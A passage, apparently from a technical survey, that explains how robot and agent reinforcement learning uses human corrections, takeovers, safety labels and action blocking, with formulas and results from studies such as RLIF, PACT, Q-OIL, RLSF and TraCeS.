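The two feedback methods also used different learning algorithms, so keeping preferences out of the reward doesn't explain the whole gap between them. The last column leaves out both the answers and the exploration they guide, so it can't show how much the answers added. In a closer test, run only in the four-room maze, an agent explored from the least-visited states instead of those the answers favoured. It ended 0.13 from the goal on average, compared with 0.02 for HuGE. An agent rewarded using the distance measure that produced the simulated answers also reached the goal in the two navigation tasks, but it did much worse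 than HuGE in the other four tasks.

Torne and colleagues then recruited 109 people in 13 countries, mostly without expertise, to guide a simulated robot arm in the kitchen task. Each person could answer up to 30 questions, which took about two minutes, and together they gave 2,678 answers. The agent learned better from these than from the simulated answers or from a smaller set given by four people. A real robot learned to draw the letter U from five imperfect demonstrations and 150 answers that one person gave over six hours. It started with the demonstrations because learning without them would have taken too long.

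### Shifting the chosen action

A person watching a robot may find it easier to say "more to the left" than to compare places. Scholten, Wout and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Feedback-based Exploration*, let a person press one of two keys to ask for more or less of an action, such as the thrust of an engine. The program shifts the action at once:

executed action = chosen action + h × (c₀ + c₁G), where G = σ²ₐ / (σ²ₐ + σ²ₕ)

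Here h is +1 or −1, σ²ₐ measures the agent's uncertainty about its own action, and σ²ₕ is a fixed uncertainty about the person's feedback. The agent estimates σ²ₐ from the disagreement between ten versions of its policy. With the paper's settings, the shift is between a quarter and three quarters of the action's range. The shifts are deliberately large because a small one could leave the agent in the wrong half of the range. The researchers set σ²ₕ to 10⁻⁸, so the shift stays near its maximum until the ten versions agree almost exactly.

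The feedback is not added to the reward. The agent stores what happened after the shifted action and learns from it like any other experience, so reinforcement learning does the fine-tuning. A second network learns to predict the corrected actions, and the critic chooses between its suggestion and the policy's own action.

With this choice, the critic would reject the remembered corrections at the glass for as long as it rated pressing highest. The person's live corrections would still work, because the program applies them after the critic has chosen. So the person would have to keep steering until the robot had collected the goal reward and the critic had learned from it.

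Scholten and colleagues tested the method in simulation on Mountain Car, swinging up a pendulum and landing a spacecraft. With simulated feedback, it learned faster than the same kind of agent without feedback. Wrong feedback hardly affected it, whereas a method that learned only from corrections failed once more than 10% of them were wrong. In one test, the simulated adviser could fly the spacecraft but not land it, and the agent learned to land anyway because the reward favoured landing. Three people also trained agents, four times each on every task they recorded, with similar results. Performance sometimes dropped again on Mountain Car, presumably because people stopped paying attention after an early success.

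### Replacing the person with a model of their corrections

In that method, the person has to watch while the agent learns. Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), in *CueLearner*, collect the corrections first. The agent takes random actions, and the trainer says in which direction each should change. A network φ learns to predict these corrections and then improves the agent's actions in small steps:

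aₖ₊₁ = aₖ + φ(s, aₖ)

The steps stop when the changes become small or after a set number of steps. During training, the agent uses these improved actions in every second run and its own in the others. The guidance ends after a set number of runs.

The researchers tried this in two simulations, using programs to give the feedback. In one, the agent played billiards and was rewarded only for pocketing a ball. In the other, a four-legged robot had to walk 5 to 15 metres to a goal without hitting anything, and its only rewards were +10 for reaching the goal and −10 for a collision.

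| | Billiards | Walking to a goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without guidance | Learned, but slowly | Learned almost nothing |
| Corrections needed | 500 to 1,000, for about a third fewer training steps | 350 to 500 |
| "Good" or "bad" labels needed for the same effect | About five times as many | About ten times as many |
| Demonstrated actions needed | About as many | 50 to 100 |

On the walking task, heading toward the goal worked about as well as guidance from demonstrations. The task therefore tested whether corrections help when rewards are rare, and it provides little evidence about a robot whose direct path is blocked.

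Schiavi and colleagues later tested a situation closer to the glass wall, where leaving sideways takes a 90-degree turn. They moved a trained walking policy into a building with doorways and narrow corridors, where it reached the goal 68% of the time, and tried to improve it with corrections. When the corrections could turn the robot by at most 60 degrees, success was 65%. When they could turn it in any direction, success fell to 61% and collisions rose from 4% to 21%. A planning program reached 93% when it could turn the robot in any direction, but only 73% with the 60-degree limit. The building required large changes of direction, and the network had not learned to make them reliably.

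For a final test, the researchers, with no outside users, gave 500 corrections in under 40 minutes, choosing between "already right", "clockwise" and "anticlockwise". These were enough to train a policy in simulation that then steered a real robot through several obstacle courses with only minor scrapes.

### Learning from missed goals without a person

An agent can also generate negative feedback for itself. Hindsight relabelling, which HuGE relies on, treats each failed attempt as a successful attempt to reach wherever the agent ended up. If the robot sets out for the goal and ends at the glass, it learns how to get to the glass but learns nothing from missing the goal. Torne and colleagues found that an agent trained this way without human guidance could walk straight into a wall between it and its goal.

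*Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that learns from its failures too. It still imitates each run as a way to reach the places it visited, but it also compares the final state with the original goal. If the two are far apart, the agent lowers its estimate that the actions it took lead to that goal, with the largest changes for the last actions of the run.

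The agent learns from its own runs which states tend to occur within about five steps of each other. The glass is six moves from the goal, so a run that ends there counts as a failure. Using straight-line distance would bring back the old problem, because the glass is close to the goal by that measure. To learn which states are within reach of the goal, the agent needs some experience of the area around it, which it got in these experiments because the starting points and goals varied.

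The table shows the average final distance from the goal over five training runs.

| Task | With negative feedback | Relabelling alone | Best of four other methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open field | 0.085 | 0.187 | 0.065 |
| Field with a round obstacle | 0.152 | 0.341 | 0.213 |
| Four rooms | 0.495 | 0.781 | 0.658 |
| Pushing a puck | 0.078 | 0.306 | 0.334 |

Negative feedback changed the ranking most in tasks where the direct path was blocked or there was an intermediate step. The four-room task was still far from solved, because the agents ended about half a unit from the goal in a space 2.4 units wide.

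Zhang and colleagues also gave agents a bad habit by first training them to move right whatever the goal. Agents that used relabelling alone never recovered, because relabelling counted each run to the right as a success at going right. Agents that also received negative feedback tried other actions again and almost caught up with agents that had started without the habit. On the field with the obstacle, negative feedback alone also worked, but slowly, because it shows the agent what failed but not what to do instead.

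All of these tests were simulations, and the method needs a goal that the program can compare with the agent's final state. The signal also applies to every action in a failed run, including the correct ones, and it is the same whether the run failed because of a poor choice, a faulty motor or an impossible goal.

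## Learning from the moments when a person takes over

Someone who sees the robot press against the glass for a few seconds may pick up a joystick, drive the robot through the doorway and let go. The timing of this intervention, or takeover, suggests that the robot was doing badly just beforehand, and the person's driving shows one way to do better.

Older methods train the robot mainly on the person's actions. In DAgger, an expert supplies the right action for states the robot has visited, and the robot learns to imitate those actions. HG-DAgger, a more practical variant, lets the person take over whenever they like and trains the robot to imitate what they do. But people can usually see that a robot is in trouble more easily than they can get it out, and they often steer clumsily. A robot that only copies them has little chance of doing better.

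### RLIF: a penalty for needing help

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses the timing of takeovers as its reward signal. The last step before a takeover earns −1 and every other step earns 0. The robot receives no reward for the task itself. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm trains on all the steps, including those the person controlled, and the robot learns to avoid whatever makes people intervene.

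This removes the reward for pressing against the glass, so it no longer matters whether the goal reward is 15 or 20. The robot can avoid a takeover by using the doorway instead. But a robot that stops in the middle of the room also earns 0 forever unless the person takes over then too, so the takeovers have to define the whole task.

The method works only if people take over at informative moments. RLIF's model of this is

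P(takeover) = β if Q_ref(s, person's action) > Q_ref(s, robot's action) + δ, and 1 − β otherwise

Q_ref is how good the person thinks an action is, δ is how much worse the robot's action must be before they react, and β is close to 1, such as 0.95. The person can be much better at judging actions than at steering.

The theory makes use of that difference. Let V* be the best possible return, V_exp the return from the person's steering, and V_ref the return of the policy behind their judgement. If people follow the model above, RLIF's shortfall from V* is at most

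min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp) + δε / (1 − γ)

Here ε is the rate at which the learned policy departs from the person's steering or from the policy behind their judgement, whichever rate is higher. The corresponding limit for DAgger contains only V* − V_exp, so it is higher when the person steers badly but judges well. The researchers conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger. But these limits describe the worst case, so a lower one does not guarantee a better result on a given task.

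The researchers varied how well the simulated human could steer. For each task, the table shows results with a skilled and an unskilled simulated human. Scores for the pen task are success rates in per cent, and for the other tasks 100 is the score of a reference expert. The last column gives the best result among four DAgger variants for each row.

| Task | Simulated human's own score | RLIF | RLIF, takeovers at random times | Best DAgger variant |
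| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rotating a pen | 90 | 88 | 43 | 79 |
| Rotating a pen | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking | 110 | 109 | 107 | 113 |
| Walking | 20 | 103 | 19 | 20 |
| Hopping | 110 | 109 | 94 | 87 |
| Hopping | 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

RLIF's lead is largest when the simulated human steers badly. On the pen and walking tasks with an unskilled human, the lead disappears if the takeovers happen at random times, so the information must come from their timing. The score also depends on how well Q_ref judges when to take over. On the walking task with the least skilled human, it fell from 103 to 67 and then 34 as the researchers made Q_ref less accurate.

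However, RLIF learned from expert data as well as from the unskilled human. Every method started with 10 or 50 recorded runs from an expert dataset. The researchers set all the rewards in those runs to 0, the highest reward RLIF gives, so RLIF treated the runs as faultless.

A human operator also trained a real robot arm, starting from five imperfect demonstrations. In 20 minutes, the arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, and it succeeded in all 20 test runs. It learned to unfold a cloth with 95% success.

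### Which earlier action caused the takeover?

RLIF penalises one step and relies on the critic to propagate the penalty to earlier steps. Like other late signals, the −1 can fall on the robot's first step away from the glass instead of on the steps where it was pressing against it.

Rewarding the robot for finishing the task as well can create another problem. Suppose the goal reward is 20 and the person drives the robot from the glass to the goal. The detour is worth 11.8, so one more press followed by the detour is worth 1 + 0.9 × 11.8 = 11.6. Pressing was worth 10 before the rescue, so the rescue has raised the value of the mistake. The detour is now worth only 0.2 more than pressing, and a small error in a neural-network critic could reverse that order.

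*Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) avoids this by using the outcome to judge only what the robot does after the person hands back control. The robot still learns to imitate the person's actions. *Res-HIL* (2026) instead penalises the robot's last three steps before a takeover, with the largest penalty on the final step. It penalises only a limited number of takeovers per run, so that the penalties do not outweigh the reward for success.

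It is also hard to say when a correction begins. A person who takes over a humanoid robot first has to adjust to its posture. In *ROVE* (2026), a humanoid wiped a whiteboard successfully 65% of the time when the penalty came after this adjustment, and 50% of the time when it came at the start of the takeover.

### Learning from late takeovers

If someone grabs the wheel just before a car hits a tree, a learner that imitates them may learn to avoid trees without learning to stay on the road. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, measured how much late takeovers hurt learning, using a simulated expert and a simulated humanoid. With the same amount of expert data, the imitation learner HG-DAgger scored 4,165 when takeovers were prompt and 3,343 when they were late.

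Their method, Learning from Delayed Interventions, treats a window of steps before each takeover as suspect, for example the last 30. It assumes that the person keeps a mental total of how bad those steps were and takes over when the total exceeds their tolerance α. A distracted person has a high α. The program cannot observe this number, so the person reports afterwards how late the takeover was:

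1. The agent had made a minor mistake.
2. It had made a serious mistake, such as one that would cause a crash within ten steps.
3. The run would have ended without immediate action.
4. The agent had already crashed, or the person could no longer save the run.

The program then counts a stretch of driving that ended in a takeover as worse than one that did not, provided the tolerance was at least as high in the stretch with the takeover. Suppose the person took over in one stretch at level 3 and left another alone at level 2. The first total was above 3 and the second was below 2, so the first stretch was worse. If the person instead took over at level 1 and left the other stretch alone at level 3, the program can't rank the two, because the totals could be 1.5 and 2.5.

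A neural network learns a cost for each step from these comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry formula on the total cost of each stretch. A harmless action appears in both kinds of stretch, so giving it a high cost does not help tell them apart. The network also trains on the expert's actions with random noise added, and the target cost is the size of the noise. The agent then learns to imitate the person wherever they drove and to choose low-cost actions everywhere.

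Human experts supervised a car in three simulated traffic tasks. The researchers asked them to become more tolerant as the car improved, so some of the delay was deliberate. The table shows how often the trained car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

| Task | Learning from Delayed Interventions | HG-DAgger | Cost learned from preferences | EIL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highway | 34% | 85% | 83% | 100% |
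| Roundabout | 24% | 36% | 32% | 30% |
| Left turn at an intersection | 40% | 45% | 46% | 44% |

EIL, an earlier method, labels steps close to a takeover as bad and steps far from one as good. Zhu and colleagues also tried labelling the whole 30-step window as bad, but that performed poorly too, probably because many of those steps were harmless.

The highway result depended on several parts of the method. The failure rate rose to 50% without the extra unsupervised runs, in which every crash counted as level 4. It rose to 58% when the program used the level the researchers had asked for instead of the level the person reported, and to 99% without the noisy expert actions. The highway task also had the most takeovers, more than 2,200. At the intersection, the car completed the turn about as often as it did with HG-DAgger.

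### Lowering the value of the bad stretch

Asking people how late they were takes effort. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, look for the mistake in the robot's own progress. Their method, PACT, builds on HIL-SERL, a system that trains on the robot's steps and the person's together and rewards only success. PACT adds the following:

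1. A neural network learns from 20 demonstrations to estimate how much of the task is complete, from 0 to 1.
2. After a successful run that included a takeover, the program looks for a point before the takeover where estimated progress drops by more than 0.045 within four steps. The bad stretch starts there and ends when progress has begun to recover, or at the takeover.
3. The program compares the critic's values for the person's first corrective action and for the action the robot would have taken. If the robot's action has the higher value, the critic is wrong by at least the difference, A.
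4. The program lowers the critic's training target for every step t in the bad stretch:

target = r + γQ(s′, a′) − ω(t) × A

The weight ω rises from 0.05 at the start of the stretch to 1 at the end. If A is 0.6, the first step loses 0.03, a step halfway through loses 0.13 and the last loses 0.6. The program also pulls the policy toward the person's action and away from the robot's.

Liu and colleagues compared PACT with HIL-SERL on five tasks with a real robot arm. PACT averaged 82.5% success, compared with 58.0% for HIL-SERL, and humans controlled 32.3% of steps, compared with 47.1%. On the hardest task, moving a part from one peg to another, PACT succeeded 62.5% of the time and HIL-SERL 10%. In a separate block-insertion test, the full method reached 90% success after 30 minutes, compared with 60% without the critic's correction and 80% without the direct pull on the policy.

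The correction did not make the critic more accurate overall. On the bad stretches, HIL-SERL's critic overestimated the return in all five tasks, while PACT's underestimated it, and PACT's error was larger in four of the five. But underestimating the return from a mistake discourages the robot from repeating it, which may be all the critic needs to do there.

PACT might miss the robot at the glass. Pressing makes no progress but loses none either, so the estimate may never drop by 0.045.

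A critic can rank the person's action above the robot's and still give both too low a value. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training a separate critic on successful human driving and on runs that ended in states a person marked as unrecoverable. The robot's main critic incurs a loss whenever it values a human-like reference action below the separate critic's estimate. Up to ten robot actions before each takeover must then rank below the reference action by at least the penalty for one step.

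ReF-HIL also sets a boundary around the kinds of action people take. If the robot's action falls outside that boundary, training pushes it back toward the reference action. Otherwise, the robot can choose the action the critic scores highest, with no penalty for differing from the person.

On five real-robot tasks, ReF-HIL succeeded in 92–100% of test runs, while HG-DAgger ranged from 5% to 87% and HIL-SERL from 0% to 17%. Removing the changes to the critic cut success on a cable-routing task from 95% to 47%. That test removed the support for human actions and the penalty on the robot's actions together, so it does not isolate the penalty's effect. The boundary did not always help, as success in gear assembly rose from 95% to 100% without it.

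### When people really take over, and how well they steer

RLIF assumes that people react to a bad action. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with eight people experienced in controlling robots remotely. Each supervised a simulated arm as it learned three tasks. People controlled about 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 steps in the 24 training runs. The researchers also trained an expert policy for each task to estimate the value of every state and action.

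Just before takeovers, the robot's actions fell short of the best available action by hardly more than they did at other times. But its progress had stalled, because for every participant the value of the robot's state had levelled off or fallen over the preceding steps. The glass wall shows why the two measures differ. If only reaching the goal counts, one press against the wall delays the goal by one step and reduces its value by 1% at γ = 0.99. That loss looks too small to justify a takeover, but the combined loss from fifty presses in a row is large enough.

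Participants took over when they thought the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the researchers had told them to do so, the instructions partly explain this finding. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) provides independent support. In that study, novices stepped in earlier than experienced operators and relied on clear cues such as stalling. One explained, "The robot was stuck near a wall."

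The corrections were far from perfect:

- After a typical corrective action, the expert policy would have needed 3.16 times as many steps to finish as after the best action. For people's full demonstrations, the figure was 1.91.
- In 30% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from finishing than when the person took control.
- Depending on the participant, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52–70% of corrections.

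People also often used a different strategy from the one the robot eventually learned, such as grasping an object from the other side. A robot that imitates them strictly may mix two incompatible strategies. *GAINS* (2026) handles this inconsistency by estimating a range of possible returns for each action and choosing actions by the low end of that range.

### Rewarding the correction

Q-OIL uses human corrections to guide exploration by adding a bonus b to the task reward for every step under human control. With an ordinary critic, the robot could learn to press in order to trigger a takeover. Suppose b is 0.5 and the person drives the robot through the six-move detour. The bonuses are worth 2.3 at the start of the detour, and the critic would pass 0.9 × 2.3 = 2.1 back to the press that provoked the takeover.

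Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore use two critics, with these training targets:

task critic: r + γQ_task(s′, a′)

optimistic critic: r + b + γQ_task(s′, a′)

The bonus b is 0 on steps the robot controls. Both targets take the value of the next state from the task critic, which never receives a bonus. Each human move in the example therefore gains 0.5, and the press gains nothing. The policy chooses actions that the optimistic critic values highly and is also pulled weakly toward the person's actions. As takeovers become rare, steps with a bonus make up less of the training data, so they have less influence.

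In simulation, Q-OIL worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while performance with a single critic fell as the bonus grew. But Q-OIL's task critic still passes the reward for success back to the mistake, so Q-OIL does not fix the inflated values that PACT corrects.

Four people then supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, in 48 training runs of 8,000 or 12,000 steps each. Q-OIL had the highest success rate and needed the fewest takeovers. HG-DAgger made some progress, but RLIF and HIL-SERL failed to learn within the step limit.

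One person trained a real robot arm to put a pen in a bowl, unbutton a shirt and insert a peg. Success was 10–50% higher than with the other methods, with almost 30% less human effort. The researchers also used Q-OIL to improve a large pretrained model that controls two arms. They compared Q-OIL with the strongest alternative, which combines reinforcement learning with imitation of the corrections but gives no bonus.

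| Two-armed task | Q-OIL success | Success without the bonus | Steps under human control, Q-OIL | Steps under human control, no bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 50% | 0% | 18.1% | 25.2% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | 70% | 30% | 10.7% | 23.8% |

The coffee result comes from only ten test runs per method, so it amounts to seven successes against three.

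### Penalising the mistake or rewarding the correction

RLIF's failure with real participants does not show that penalties do harm. HIL-SERL also failed, and it gives no penalty for takeovers, so training may have been too short for methods that do not push the robot toward the corrections. A penalty on one step per takeover is also sparse, whereas a bonus would mark every step a person controlled, which was about a fifth of all steps in the eight-person data.

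PACT's block-insertion test is better evidence for negative feedback, because removing the critic's correction lowered success by 30 percentage points. But besides penalising the mistake, PACT pulls the policy toward the person's action and uses that action to set the size of the penalty. Q-OIL's experiments did not include PACT or ReF-HIL, so they do not show which of the three works best.

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, tested the two halves of a takeover separately. Their program shows the person a forecast of the car's next ten steps. If the person takes over, the program records that the person's action was better than the car's, both in the current state and in the next few forecast states. With real human supervision, the car reached its destination in 76% of test runs, compared with 46% for the best alternative.

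The researchers then used a simulated human to test the method with parts of each comparison replaced. The success rate was 81% with the full method, 45% with a random action in place of the person's, and 38% with a random action in place of the rejected one. When the car only imitated the person's action in the forecast states, the success rate was 36%. In this task, at least, the training data needed to include both the action the person rejected and the one they took instead.

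The takeover signal can be kept out of the reward. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid* (2026) trains a network to predict takeovers and uses its predictions only when updating the policy. The critic still estimates only the task reward, so a badly timed takeover cannot distort the value of every earlier step. Knox and Stone had recommended a similar separation after comparing ways to use a trainer's judgements.

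### How the simulated human affects the ranking

RLIF's main comparison with DAgger used a simulated human who took over exactly as RLIF assumes. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) assumes instead that people take over when their own action seems better than the one they expect from the robot, by enough to justify the effort. Its method learns from that rule and came first or tied for first on four simulated tasks in which the takeovers also followed the rule. RLIF gave unreliable results on those tasks, possibly because it had too little data. In a study with ten people, the rule predicted takeovers better than a neural network did, but Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that it ignores how people wait to see whether a robot recovers.

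Teegavarapu and colleagues measured how much this choice matters by running the same six methods with three simulated humans. One took over when progress stalled, one when the robot's action was poor, and one at random. HG-DAgger did relatively well with the human who reacted to poor actions, and HIL-SERL with the one who took over at random. Only the human who reacted to stalled progress produced the same ranking of methods as the four real people.

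That simulated human is still a crude imitation. On new data, it predicted 61% of real takeovers, compared with 45% for the rule based on poor actions, but more than four in five of its predicted takeovers were false alarms. The perfect match in rankings is also partly luck, because RLIF and HIL-SERL both failed with real people and it means little which of them ranked higher.

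## Keeping the agent out of dangerous states with learned costs and blocking

A penalty puts harm and reward on the same scale, so someone has to decide how much reward a given amount of harm is worth. For dangerous behaviour, engineers often avoid that decision by measuring harm with a separate *cost function* and limiting its total. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, give the example of a self-driving car. The reward can simply be the time it takes to reach the destination, but the cost function has to cover aggressive lane changes, risky overtaking and much else, and it depends on every other vehicle nearby. Because the two are separate, the cost function can be learned from people's feedback without changing the reward.

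### Limiting harm instead of pricing it

The constrained problem is to find the policy π that

maximises J_R(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

J_R is the expected return, J_C is the expected total cost, and d is the limit on that cost. Suppose d is 0.1, a fast route has a reward of 10 and an expected cost of 0.3, and a safe route has a reward of 7 and no cost. With a fixed penalty of λ per unit of cost, the fast route is worth 10 − 0.3λ, which equals the safe route's 7 when λ is 10.

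| Rule | What the agent does | Expected reward | Expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed penalty below 10 | Always takes the fast route | 10 | 0.3 |
| Fixed penalty above 10 | Always takes the safe route | 7 | 0 |
| Limit of 0.1 on the cost | Takes the fast route one time in three | 8 | 0.1 |

No fixed penalty makes the agent choose the mixture in the last row, because at a penalty of exactly 10 every mixture is equally good. The limit is also easier to leave unchanged when the reward changes. If an engineer multiplies all the rewards by ten, the critical penalty rises from 10 to 100, but the limit can stay at 0.1.

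The usual way to solve the constrained problem is to let the training procedure adjust the penalty. It uses the *Lagrangian*:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ[J_C(π) − d]

The agent changes its policy to raise L. After each round, the program changes λ by η[J_C(π) − d], where η is a small step size, and never lets λ fall below 0. The penalty therefore rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under. In the example, λ rises by 0.2η after a round on the fast route and falls by 0.1η after a round on the safe one. It ends up oscillating around 10, and the agent takes the fast route in about a third of the rounds. The average cost across rounds matches the limit, but if training stops at the wrong moment, the resulting agent always takes the fast route.

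A limit on expected cost still permits some harm. If the cost of 0.3 is a 30% chance of a collision, the constrained agent collides in one run in ten.

### Learning the cost from labelled runs

The program also needs the cost function, which it can learn from delayed takeovers, as in Zhu and colleagues' method, or from danger labels, as in Chirra and colleagues' Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF). In RLSF, a person watches a whole run and then labels each segment, marking it unsafe if it contains even one unsafe state. In simple tasks, the whole run is one segment.

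The program has to work out which states were to blame. In principle, the probability that a segment is safe is the product of the probabilities that its states are safe. Over long segments, this product becomes too small to train on. If each of 1,000 states is 99% likely to be safe, the product is about 0.00004. RLSF therefore copies the segment's label onto every state in it and trains an ordinary classifier on these noisy labels. With enough data, the classifier's estimate for a state approaches

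P(safe) = appearances in safe segments / appearances in all segments

A state gets a cost of 1 if this estimate is below one half, and 0 otherwise. If the labels are correct, a truly unsafe state never appears in a safe segment, so its estimate is 0. But a harmless state's estimate can also be below one half. Suppose a corridor leads to a cliff and appears in 10 safe segments and 20 that end in a fall. Its estimate is one third, so the agent learns to avoid the corridor as well as the cliff.

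All such errors are on the cautious side. A policy that keeps the learned cost under the limit also keeps the true cost under it, as long as the labels are correct and cover every state the agent visits.

To save the person effort, RLSF requests feedback on a run only if it contains enough states unlike those already labelled. Requests become rarer as the agent settles into familiar behaviour. In one comparison, this rule led to about 1,950 requests and better results than several other ways of choosing 2,000 requests.

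A script with access to the true cost gave all the feedback in Chirra and colleagues' experiments. In one task that restricts where the agent may go, the RLSF agent broke the rule on 1.9% of steps, compared with 11.4% and 35.2% for two other methods that learned from feedback. In 7 of 11 benchmark tasks, its performance came within about 80% of the best run of PPO-Lagrangian, a standard constrained algorithm which had access to the true cost. A four-legged robot trained on the cost learned for a simpler robot broke the rule on 0.18% of steps, compared with 0.63% when it trained on the true cost, but it also earned less reward.

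Labels for whole runs were too coarse for the Goal, Push and driving tasks, so the script labelled every state separately. In Goal and Push, the agent touches small obstacles only briefly. In the driving tasks, an untrained car was in danger so often that every long segment would have been unsafe, and the classifier would have had no safe segments for comparison. A person labelling in place of the script would have the most work to do in the tasks that closely resemble real driving.

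### Finding the steps that led to a rejection

RLSF has to know the limit d, but a person who rejects a run may not be able to state one. Leaving the lane to avoid an animal may be acceptable at low speed and unacceptable at high speed on a clear road. Low, Gong and Kumar (2026), in *TraCeS*, developed a method that learns from "acceptable" and "unacceptable" labels without knowing the cost or the limit. It assumes that later behaviour cannot undo a violation, so the probability that a run is still acceptable can only fall as the run goes on:

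P(acceptable) = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_T

A neural network processes the run in order and estimates a factor f between 0 and 1 for each of the T steps. Steps that are common in acceptable runs get a factor near 1, even when they occur in a rejected run, while steps that occur mostly in rejected runs get a lower factor. If the factors are 1, 0.5 and 1, the run has a 50% chance of being acceptable, and only the second step lowers that chance.

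The cost of a step is −log f, which gives 0, 0.69 and 0 in this example. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so an ordinary constrained algorithm can use these costs. If the engineer wants at least 90% of runs to be acceptable, the limit on the average total cost is −log 0.9, or about 0.105.

This limit can be much stricter than the 90% target. Suppose nine runs in ten are certain to be acceptable and the tenth has a 0.01 probability of being acceptable. The average probability is 0.901, which meets the target, but the average cost is 0.46, more than four times the limit. The difference shrinks as the runs' probabilities become more alike.

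TraCeS kept the average true cost under the hidden limit of 25 in all eight main benchmark tasks. RLSF, which was given the limit, did so in seven. TraCeS earned more reward than RLSF in six tasks and needed fewer labelled runs in six. On a walking task, RLSF earned more reward, 2,798 to 2,211, but used 15,227 labelled runs to TraCeS's 5,735. A simpler method that also had to learn both the cost and the limit exceeded 25 in five tasks. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it in three, even with the true cost. Low and colleagues attribute this to the penalty moving back and forth.

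Those labels came from the simulator's true cost. In a small additional study, a person judged whether a simulated running robot fell within 150 steps. With only 100 human labels per training run, TraCeS produced acceptable behaviour more often than RLSF and the simpler method. This is encouraging, but a fall is easy to recognise, and the study does not test the context-dependent judgements that motivated TraCeS.

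### Why comparisons can underestimate danger

People can also compare two runs and say which is safer. The Bradley–Terry model then applies to costs as it does to returns, with the person more likely to prefer the run with the lower total cost. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, argue that this model learns the order of the runs well but can get their total costs wrong, and a constraint depends on those totals.

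Accidents make the problem worse because one often leads to another, so a few runs have very high costs. Suppose nine runs cost 0 and the tenth costs 100. If the learned cost of the tenth run is only 6, the model already gives the right preference a probability of 99.8%, so further training barely raises the cost. The learned average is then 0.6, and the agent appears safe under a limit of 5 even though its true average is 10.

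The proposed remedy also uses a "safe" or "unsafe" label for each run. The ordinary loss pushes the learned cost of unsafe runs above the limit, but Li and colleagues push it above the limit plus a margin δ, called a *dead zone*. While the agent trains, the program adjusts δ so that the share of runs it predicts to be unsafe matches the share labelled unsafe. Another term in the loss rewards variation in the learned costs, since nearly equal costs give the agent little guidance.

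In the table, each pair of numbers is the average return followed by the average true cost.

| Task and cost limit | True cost known | With dead zone | Standard preference model | RLSF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal, 20 | 23.5 / 20.7 | 23.4 / 18.5 | 24.3 / 27.0 | 5.8 / 8.2 |
| Push, 35 | 4.8 / 36.2 | 3.2 / 34.9 | 4.1 / 41.9 | 1.1 / 20.1 |
| Button, 40 | 9.0 / 38.3 | 8.7 / 37.5 | 9.0 / 50.8 | −2.0 / 4.3 |

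The standard model exceeded the limit in five of six robotic tasks, while the version with the dead zone stayed within it in all six. Li and colleagues suggest that RLSF was too cautious here because it learned from segments and overestimated the cost. In Chirra and colleagues' own test on a similar Goal task, RLSF had a label for every state and a higher limit. It earned 24.7, close to the 26.2 earned by an agent given the actual cost, which fits that explanation.

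The theory shows that the dead zone raises the learned cost of unsafe runs, but not that the cost reaches the right level. In the Goal and Push tasks, an initial margin of 1 worked best, while 0.1 was too small and 2 made the agent overcautious. The method also assumes that people's answers contain no errors.

Preferences from a large group are also difficult to use because people may agree about what is dangerous but still want different things. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, trained a reward model on simulated runs where most users wanted the agent to stand still and a minority wanted it to move fast. The majority supplied ten times as much data. The model correctly scored safe runs above unsafe ones, but it also scored standing still above moving fast. An engineer who adds this model to the reward for a new task therefore rewards standing still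 as well as safety. The result also depends heavily on how much weight the model gets in the combined reward.

Lin and Brown instead use the preferences to learn a set of short behaviours that people approve of. A new agent chooses among these behaviours using only the reward for its own task. Since each behaviour avoids what people consider unsafe, the agent needs no safety reward. In simulation, the method greatly reduced the safety cost, and agents performed about as well as those trained with the true safety signal.

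### Why a penalty cannot prevent the first accident

An agent that learns by trial and error with no prior knowledge avoids a dangerous action only after trying it or a similar one. A larger penalty, no matter how large, does not prevent the first accident, because the agent has not received the penalty yet. A learned cost has the same weakness if all its examples come from the agent's own accidents.

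A person can prevent even the first accident by blocking dangerous actions before they take effect. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this method, called *action pruning*, with a grid containing lava pits. If the agent tries to step into the lava, it stays where it is and receives a reward of −200 or lower, so it learns from the mistake without suffering the harm. The method works with any learning algorithm because it changes only the actions that reach the environment and the states and rewards that come back.

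The person does not need to know the action values exactly. Suppose each of their estimates is within β of the true value, and they block every action whose estimate is more than 2β below the highest in that state. They never block the best action, because its estimate is at most β too low and any other action's is at most β too high. Every action they allow is at most 4β worse than the best. An agent that makes such a mistake on every step can lose up to 4β/(1 − γ), which is 40β at γ = 0.9. Abel and colleagues give 4β as the limit for the agent's whole policy, which is too low.

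One test of blocking used a simple game where exceeding a speed limit counted as a catastrophe, with a program in place of the person. After 400,000 actions, an agent without blocking performed almost as well as one with it, but its total reward over all of training was about five times worse. In a simulated taxi task, agents also learned faster when blocking kept them from dropping passengers in the wrong place, because they had fewer useless states to explore.

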